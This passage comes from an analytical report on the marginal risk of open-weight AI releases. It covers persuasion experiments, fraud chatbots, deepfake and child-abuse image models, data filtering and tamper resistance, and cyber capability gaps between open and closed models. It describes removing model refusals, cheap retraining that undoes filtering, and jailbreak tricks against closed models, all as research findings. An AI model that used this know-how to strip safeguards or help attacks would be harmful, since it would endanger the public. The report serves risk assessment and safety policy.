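Here *p* and *q* are the two groups' true success rates, and the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Suppose 20% of people succeed with search alone, 40% with the refusal-removed version and 46% with the domain-trained one. Detecting the gain from 20% to 40% takes about 79 people per group, close to what Active Site had. Detecting the gain from 40% to 46% takes about 1,065 per group. If domain training raised success to 60% instead, about 94 per group would be enough. An affordable trial could therefore detect a large difference from domain training, but probably not a small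 one. Scoring each person on many questions or stages would help, because it gives more information than a single pass or fail.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but one of its authors, writing for METR, considers money less of an obstacle than finding people able to run such a study. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while the volunteers were still at work. The author wants trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. But the proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger, and the author accepts that it doesn't work when a release can't be reversed. An open-weight model would therefore need a trial before its release.

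## Persuasion, fraud and sexual imagery

Some misuses don't require anyone to turn a model's advice into living cells, which most of the laboratory novices failed to do. A scammer can send a model's message unedited, and a fake photograph does harm as soon as someone shares it. A search engine is a poor baseline for these uses because it can't argue with anyone or make a picture. The realistic alternatives are a hired writer, photo-editing software or a closed model.

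### Training a model to persuade

The best evidence on persuasion comes from three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final opinion, in points, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

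Researchers tried to make two of Meta's open models more persuasive, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. They used two methods, separately and together. The first was to fine-tune the model on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. The second left the model's weights unchanged and used a separate model, trained to predict which reply would shift opinion most, to choose which one of several candidate replies the participant saw.

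| Version | Effect of the small model (points) | Effect of the large model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Replies chosen by a second model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Choosing the replies added 2.32 points on average across the two models. Fine-tuning added 0.26, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With a second model choosing its replies, the small model became about 50% more persuasive and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model that scored 8.55 in the same experiment.

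In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says this shows that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones. That description is loose, since fine-tuning the small model itself did little. The best-performing combination relied on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a closed service, to choose the replies, so a person could not run it entirely from downloaded weights. The researchers had also trained the "ordinary" versions themselves, for general conversation, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain over the models as Meta released them.

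Broader post-training still mattered more than model size or personalization. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.59 points more persuasive, and that giving the model information about the participant added 0.43 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.50 points. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to make the later version better at changing political opinions. A developer can apparently make a model much more persuasive by accident, and anyone who downloads an open model made this way gets that skill without having to train it.

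A written instruction to use facts and evidence also made the model more persuasive, adding 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The reply-choosing model added almost exactly the same amount to the open models. This weakens the case that modification is the main danger in political persuasion, because someone with a willing model and a sensible instruction already has much of the benefit.

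### The cost in accuracy

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the model versions and instructions tested. But the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Choosing replies for persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, and the share was 12.53 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but hardly improved persuasion.

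The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instruction and training. It would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. Another language model rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Meta model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* explains the inaccuracy by suggesting that a model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones. This is mildly discouraging for someone planning a disinformation campaign, because lying brings no extra benefit. But even a campaigner with no wish to deceive could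 end up spreading a lot of false information.

### Closed models are already better than expert humans

A modified open model competes with closed models that are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared leading closed models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for an average of eight paid hours and could win cash prizes, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models had no special training for the task, only a written instruction to rely on information.

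Much of the models' advantage came from the volume of text they produced. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had since been coached.

A political campaign or propaganda office that can use a closed model gains little persuasive power from a modified open one. The open model's advantage is that nobody monitors its use. Even that advantage may be small, because a closed model's developer would have to recognise the conversations as abuse, and political argument is mostly legal and looks much the same whoever writes it.

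It is also uncertain how far these results apply outside an experiment. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, the study's closest equivalent to a page found through a search engine. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and few people would otherwise spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot. AISI, whose researchers helped run the experiments, says there is little evidence so far that anyone is using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. The 2026 paper cites reports that covert influence operations have begun holding two-way conversations with the public, so attempts may have started, though their effect is unknown.

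### Fraud, and chatbots sold to criminals

Scams depend on persuading people to hand over money, and the closest experimental evidence on this is the final study in the 2026 paper. Participants had money that they could give to Save the Children, and models were more than three times as effective at raising donations as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The charity was real, whereas a scammer also needs a false identity that survives checking and a way to receive money that a bank won't block. A model's persuasiveness helps only a little with either. But a shortage of workers limits scams that depend on long conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI to ease that shortage. This would raise the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

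None of this requires a model trained for crime, but criminals can buy chatbots that sellers advertise as made for it. A seller may have trained a model on material about fraud, downloaded a model after someone else removed its refusals, or passed customers' questions to a commercial service with an instruction to act as a criminal. The buyer sees much the same chat window in each case.

There are good reasons to suspect that these products are mostly ordinary models sold under a new name. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are available free, so a seller has little reason to pay for training. Customers can't inspect the weights, and a cheated criminal is unlikely to complain to the authorities. Training may also add little, since ordinary models already write fluent, friendly emails, and in the persuasion experiments, fine-tuning on thousands of successful conversations barely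 improved the models.

There seems to be no good public evidence that fine-tuning has made any chatbot on sale better at fraud. Identifying the model a product runs on wouldn't show whether the seller had fine-tuned it. A researcher would need to give the product and the suspected original model the same harmless tasks and see whether the product did them better.

The sceptical view has limits. A large scam operation has years of records showing which approaches worked, and might get more from fine-tuning than the researchers did with political arguments. A relabelled model, even if falsely advertised, can still help a buyer who lacks the patience to find one that will comply.

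The debate about open weights depends partly on whether a scammer's chatbot runs on a commercial service or a modified open model. If it depends on a commercial service, the developer can cut it off, and the fraud is no argument against releasing weights. If it runs on a modified open model, the question is how much worse the scammer would have done without that model, which is very hard to measure. A bank's records show that a customer sent money to a stranger, but not who or what wrote the messages that persuaded them.

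### Image models adapted to depict real people

A general image model can produce a picture of a woman waiting for a bus. As released, it can't reliably produce a picture of one particular woman who wasn't in its training data, and removing its refusals doesn't change that. Further training on photographs of her can. Modification here supplies an ability that the released model lacked, unlike in the biology tests, where most of the gain came from willingness and better searching. (Celebrities are a partial exception, because the original training data may already include them.)

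In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured the supply of such models. On one popular sharing site, they found 34,439 models whose makers had labelled them as depicting a celebrity. People downloaded these models about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The makers applied the label loosely, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also checked about 15,000 image models by hand across two sites and found just over 2,000 that depicted identifiable people. Of these models, 96% depicted women.

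A few accounts uploaded a large share of the celebrity models. Of the about 2,800 accounts that had uploaded them, half had shared only one model, while one account had shared 975. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

The study used only the models' descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no images. It therefore shows which models people supplied and downloaded, not how they used them. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had a sexually suggestive label, and well under 1% had an explicit one. The share meant for sexual images is probably well above the labelled share, though nobody knows by how much. The site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a good reason to be discreet, and many of the models depicted performers in adult films.

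Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a developer released a more capable open image model that was cheap to adapt, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The researchers examined adapted versions of that model from December and found that about 44% depicted real people. Older open models were already available for the same purpose, so the jump suggests that a new release can add to the harm even when the baseline includes earlier open models. The jump doesn't prove this, because interest was growing anyway and some makers presumably just switched from an older model.

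### Sexual abuse images of children

Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove such material online, counted 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in the previous year, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

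Although the total rose only modestly, the number of videos rose sharply. The 2025 total included 3,443 videos, as Jacques (2026) reports in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the figure for 2024 as 13. If the counts are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Of the 2025 AI videos, 65% fell into the most extreme category under UK law, compared with 43% of the videos made without AI.

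Realistic AI-made material appears in a small share of the child sexual abuse reports that the Internet Watch Foundation receives. The charity's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 311,610 confirmed reports that year, so fewer than one in 600 involved realistic AI material, although a single report can contain many images.

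However, the counts may be too low. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), analysts identify AI-made material partly by looking for obvious mistakes in the picture. As the models improve, they make fewer mistakes, so analysts may take more of their output for real photographs. The figures also don't give the number of victims. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

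Children's own reports give a better idea of the victims. A British service lets young people ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports involving images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have come from ordinary editing software or from tools that needed no fine-tuning.

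Public sharing sites have had some success in keeping out models made for this purpose. Hawkins and colleagues found none on the sites they studied that were designed to produce realistic pictures of children, and the site with the celebrity models had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for abuse material. Models of adult women were much easier to find on the same site. Enforcement reduces the number of models shared openly, but it can't reach those that offenders share privately.

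### How the three cases compare

Sexual imagery is the clearest case of modification adding harm. The extra training gives the model a new ability, and the images can hurt someone without the user needing a laboratory or having to deceive anyone. The alternatives are also worse for the offender, because photo-editing software takes skill and time for each picture and closed image models usually filter what they produce. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in 2024, and later evidence supports that judgment.

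| | What modification added | Main alternative | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Little from fine-tuning itself; more from a second model that chose replies | Closed models, which already beat expert humans | Strong effects in experiments, little evidence of malicious use at scale |
| Fraud | Willingness; no good evidence of extra skill | Closed models and human writers | Real victims, but the contribution of modified models is unknown |
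| Sexual imagery | The ability to depict a chosen person | Photo editing and filtered closed models | Real victims and thousands of confirmed images |

The best experiments are on persuasion, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of people. Nobody could ethically run a trial to measure how much faster volunteers make abusive images with a modified model, but such a trial is hardly needed because each image is itself evidence of harm. For fraud, there is no good trial of modified models, and no way to tell afterwards whether a fraudster used one.

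The conclusion about imagery could still change. If widely available tools can fake a convincing picture of someone from a single photograph without further training, modified models will add less to what offenders can already do. The marginal risk of releasing another adaptable image model would then fall, even if the number of victims kept rising.

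## Can a model be released in a form that resists harmful training?

The objection to testing only the released version of a model holds only if the model is cheap to modify. If a developer could make harmful training slow and expensive enough, nearly everyone would have to use the model as published, and testing that version would be a fair guide to its risks. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by modifying the model.

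Safety training added after pretraining is easy to undo, so some researchers have turned to pretraining itself. They hope that a model that never learned the relevant facts will be hard to adapt for harm.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the data before a model learns from it. This protection might last longer than refusals, which only hide what the model has learned. If the developer of the biscuit factory's model had left out every page about safety cut-outs, someone who removed the refusals would get only a vague or wrong answer. They would have to find and supply the missing pages, or similar material, to get a good one.

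In the invented yeast test, most of the gain came from removing refusals. With a well-filtered model, removing refusals should achieve little, and more of the gain should come from training on the subject, which requires data and some judgement about which data to use. Testing only a version with refusals removed is therefore even less adequate for a filtered model than for an unfiltered one.

Filtering is also imprecise, because a broad filter removes useful biology along with the dangerous parts and a narrow one lets some dangerous pages through. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models kept their useful abilities, and their lead over random guessing on a test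 of harmful capabilities fell by a third.

### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how hard it is to restore knowledge filtered out of a model's training data. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

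One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter removed everything flagged. A looser one used a second program to let harmless documents back in during a short final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

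The researchers measured knowledge with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not decline.

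The team then trained the models further on relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly disabled the rival safeguard. That helps people like the factory's technicians, who might otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

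O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be getting good data. Their further training used about 24,000 documents assembled by other researchers, who reported spending more than $200,000 on the collection and its accompanying tests. Assembling truly dangerous material might take even more expertise.

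This is plausible but untested. Nobody knows how good the data has to be, and a cheap, carelessly assembled dataset might work nearly as well as an expensive one. The cost also has to deter the first person who tries, because that person can share the dataset or the retrained model with everyone else.

The researchers also used modest models, which they trained only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the standard test and did not turn into chatbots. The experiment is good evidence that filtering beats the safeguards it was compared with, but weaker evidence of how a large modern model would behave.

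### Putting the missing text in front of the model

A person can also make up for a model's missing knowledge without training, by giving it the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary along with the question. A safeguard added after pretraining could prevent this, but it did not survive further training.

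A model connected to a search engine can retrieve text that was filtered out of its training data, so filtering offers little protection when the information is easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model used in this way probably adds little, because the person could have used the search engine directly. On this view, filtering only has to reduce the model's advantage over a web search.

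The reply is strongest when the right page is easy to find and clear. But a model can also explain a difficult paper and apply it to someone's particular problem, and the filtered models could evidently use a passage once they had it. The test also didn't measure whether the models could find the right passage, because the researchers supplied it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggested that much of a model's benefit to novices came from helping them find the right source. A model that had never learned a subject might, like a novice, be bad at this, and filtering would then remove much of its usefulness.

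Casper and colleagues list this among their open problems. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. As far as they knew, nobody had directly compared large models with and without knowledge of a field on realistic search tasks.

### Protein models and the $80 repair

AISI researchers reached a more pessimistic conclusion in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences in proteins instead of sentences. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein.

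Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of the specialised biological models it examined, compared with 95% of leading language models. Developers who protect open biological models often do so by leaving data on viruses out of training.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

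The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data, which restored nearly all of their lost performance at making statistical predictions about viral proteins. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, which they priced at $47 to $79. This result doesn't show that anyone could do harm with the models, and the researchers say no benchmark yet connects such prediction scores to biological risk. They also trained only one model of each kind at each size, all from a single family that is relatively weak on viruses.

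Two earlier studies of biological models had similar results. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could rapidly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences that its developers had trained without data from viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Further training restored part of the missing ability. On one prediction task, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the retrained model scored 0.59 and an existing specialist tool scored 0.8. The safeguard was therefore imperfect, but on that task, getting around it gave people no advantage over using the existing tool.

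### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two AISI-linked studies differ less on the cost of harmful training than their conclusions suggest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues called filtering a success because it held up far longer than earlier safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it was not durable because a person with modest resources could afford enough training to overcome it.

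The second standard is the one that matters for deciding which version of a model to test. A cost of $80 would hardly deter a hobbyist, so filtering can protect an open model of this size only if it is difficult to find the data and know what to do with it.

The two kinds of model do differ in how easy their training data is to find. Protein sequences are mostly available in public databases, in a consistent format that records where each one came from. Practical knowledge about laboratory work is scattered across documents of uneven quality, and some of it is tacit. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, which is reasonable for proteins but would be misleading for a subject where experts have to select every document.

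The tests also differ, because the protein models mainly had to predict sequences, the same task they were further trained on, while the language models had to answer questions using facts from the text. That ability is probably harder to restore by simple repetition.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the sensitive data. They found some support for controlling data, because their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict its sequences well and did not readily learn to do so from other families. But restricting new data can't remove what is already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but does not block it. It also predicts that language models will help people remove such safeguards, which would make a lack of expertise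 less of a barrier.

### Half the biology data in gpt-oss

A filter also has to remove enough dangerous material to make a difference. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-120b, it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half and reused an earlier model's filters for dangerous material. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by removing the refusals from gpt-oss and o4-mini and comparing the two. o4-mini is a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They expected it to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally well.

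Cutting the data in half therefore had no clear effect. Documents on a subject repeat one another, so half of them may still contain nearly every important fact many times. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* was designed to remove the whole subject, including many harmless documents that mentioned it.

The comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways, and OpenAI did not train one copy of gpt-oss on the full data and another on the reduced data. Wallace and colleagues also see some hope in the result, since if the missing half made so little difference, someone who restored it through fine-tuning might not gain much. But that would be only because the released model was already about as capable as it would have been without the cut.

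### Does resistance grow with the model?

All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading open ones, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less durable as models grow. Researchers agree that a good filter has a larger initial effect on a larger model, but they disagree about how hard that effect is to reverse.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole documents from the training data or only the medical words and phrases within them. At the largest size, removing only the words and phrases left the model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For removing whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

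They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data. After the finer filtering, models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than unfiltered models did. After document filtering, they refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer's choice of filtering method can therefore affect its other safeguards.

But Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rose with size in protein models. The disagreement comes partly from how the two teams scaled training. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, so the same amount of retraining became a smaller share of the total, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data.

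A third study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), helps to separate these effects. It also used medicine and counted the tokens needed to bring a filtered model's predictions of medical text back to the unfiltered level. With document filtering alone, the number fell slightly as models grew. The study then added a second defence, which regularly pushed the model away from medical text throughout pretraining. With both defences, the number rose about fivefold.

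| Study | Models | Retraining needed as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Language, 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | A smaller share of the original training |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Language, 113 million to 1.03 billion | From 130,000 tokens to 100,000 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression during pretraining | The same | From 390,000 tokens to 2.09 million |
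| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 8 million to 3 billion | More tokens and a larger share of the original training |

Each token costs more to process in a larger model, so the total cost can rise even when the number of tokens stays the same. For the measure that was hardest to restore, the protein study's prices imply a cost of roughly $1 at 150 million parameters, $14 at 650 million and $47 to $79 at 3 billion. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a protein model a hundred times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would cost about $5,000 to $8,000 to restore, though this extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence. That amount might stop a casual user but not a well-funded group.

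Glarou and Jaggi report the most promising trend. At about a billion parameters, their combined defence required 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone, with little loss of general ability, although performance fell in biology, the subject closest to medicine. But at the protein study's prices, retraining a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens would cost well under a dollar. The advantage also narrowed with further training, and on medical questions the protected models ended up level with those that had only had the finer kind of filtering. The trend would have to continue over a very large range of model sizes before the cost became a serious obstacle.

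Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model's lack of harmful information can't by itself guarantee that training will be slow to restore it, and that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* may largely reflect how the models were tested. Their experiments on those models were short, with three runs of each kind, so they don't settle how much protection data filtering gives. They do show that it is risky for a developer to treat a good result from one set of tests as a guarantee.

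### What nobody has solved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracing copies of a model after release. Several of them would limit what filtering could do even if it became much more durable.

Filtering training data seems to suit some harms better than others. It works best on precise scientific knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. It probably also works less well against fraud and persuasion, since a scam email takes little more than fluent writing. Cybersecurity is difficult because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to protect it. Filtering can't stop someone from adapting an image model to depict a private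 individual, because the photographs needed to do this were probably never in the original data.

Developers also don't know whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless material that passes the filter, or whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from each example. Filtering has to work across many languages, and developers may not discover a mistake until an expensive training run ends.

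Methods applied after pretraining still offer only limited resistance to harmful training. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams tested these methods, even the most resistant lasted only several hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false information about dangerous subjects, but found no convincing benefit beyond filtering. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with biology in general.

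Researchers also have no agreed way to measure success. They count training steps, tokens, computing or money, and a safeguard that resists one kind of modification may fail against another. Casper and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether models can be made resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, since even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

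They also reviewed developers' reports on the ten most widely downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025. The developers of six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training designed to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss came with published tests of modified versions. Developers may have done more than they reported. Technical reports often omit how much data a developer removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter was as thorough as the one in *Deep Ignorance* or as limited as OpenAI's cut to its biology data.

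## Which comparison to make, and what happens when it moves

Whether a developer filters its data or tests a modified version, the resulting score means little without a comparison. In the invented yeast test, the choice of comparison changed one model's added risk from 1 point to 26. Those figures were for a single moment, but in practice the alternatives keep improving, so a model that would have looked alarming in January can look ordinary by July without being altered.

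### Web search

A comparison with web search measures what people gain from having a model at all. This baseline is useful because it hardly changes. A search engine without AI-written answers does roughly what it did in 2023, so researchers can compare trials from different years and see whether the gain is growing.

In 2023 and 2024, this comparison suited defenders of open release, because models then seemed to offer little that a search engine didn't. Peppin and colleagues relied partly on trials that had found no clear advantage over the internet. As models improve, the same comparison suits critics, since a better model can only widen the gap.

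The weakness of comparing a model with a search engine is that hardly anyone who wants to misuse a model in late 2026 has only a search engine. If a company cancelled a release, these people would keep using the models they already had. The comparison therefore measures the effect of all available models together. A government needs that figure to judge whether open models as a group have made an attack easier, but it is too large for a company deciding whether to release one more model.

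### Open models that people already have

Developers of open models usually prefer to compare a new release with earlier ones. NTIA included this comparison in its conditions for restricting weights, and Thinking Machines relied on it for Inkling. Of the three comparisons, it is also the closest to the marginal risk formula, in which the world without the release still contains every model people have already downloaded.

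Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", meaning what the model adds to existing technology, because OpenAI could do so little about gpt-oss-120b after releasing it. The same fact could support the opposite conclusion, since a company that can't correct a mistake has more reason to worry about the total damage its model could do. Their reasoning makes more sense as a point about how a developer can defend a release. The developer of a closed model can defend a dangerous capability by pointing to its safeguards. Once users can remove the safeguards, the developer's main remaining defence is that people could already get the same capability elsewhere.

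This comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the earlier models are. A new model that is as dangerous as the most dangerous one already available adds no marginal risk, whether that earlier model is harmless or very dangerous. The result also depends on modifying both models in the same way, which OpenAI didn't do.

### Closed models, and the size of their lead

Comparing an open release with closed models shows whether the release introduces a new level of capability or only makes an existing one more widely available. AISI cares about the gap between open and closed models because it gives defenders time. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model.

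In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. AISI tested the models on 70 short security tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. On the network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

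These figures cover only cybersecurity. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. A version trained for cybersecurity might have been closer still.

A gap of a few months can mean a very large difference in skill if closed models have just improved quickly, as they did in the spring of 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measured how far a model could get towards turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well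 behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they like on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so six or seven times in ten. The network had no human defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so a completed run doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company.

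K3 was still clearly better than the previous open leader, GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on the browser flaws and reached step 11 on the network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found, in separate tests, that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. On the browser flaws, K3 was 8 points ahead or 44 points behind, depending on which model it was compared with.

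Open and closed models may not be independent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" a closed Anthropic model, which means training K3 on that model's best outputs. If he is right, a company that launches a strong closed model also helps improve the next open one, without publishing any weights.

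### Equal skill, unequal access

UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do. The 76% therefore measures skill. The public gets versions with the safeguards on, so someone with a new account would probably get much less. K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a sharper contrast in tests by the safety organisation SaferAI. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology, but it refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish testing it on cybersecurity. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the greatest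 risk.

Refusals can make a stronger model less useful to an attacker than a weaker one. As a rough calculation, suppose a closed model solves 76% of the tasks it attempts, and an open one solves 32% but never refuses. The closed model would have to cooperate on about 42% of requests (32 ÷ 76) to be as useful to the attacker. If it cooperated on only 10%, the attacker would succeed less than 8% of the time, compared with 32% using the open model.

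Real refusals aren't random, though, and a single trick that works on every request would give an attacker the full 76%. FAR.AI found hundreds of such tricks for two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can block each trick once they learn of it. A fair estimate of what closed models offer an attacker lies between nothing and their full skill, and changes from month to month.

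Price matters too. One long attempt at the network attack cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model was considerably less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Open developers close to the frontier have a reason to compare their models with closed ones, because closed models are nearly always ahead. Anyone who ignores safeguards can use this comparison to justify almost any release. Suppose one of the US companies had published the weights of a model that scored 76% in July. The release would have added nothing to what closed models could already do, but it would have raised the best score available without safeguards from 32% to 76%.

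### How small steps cross a line

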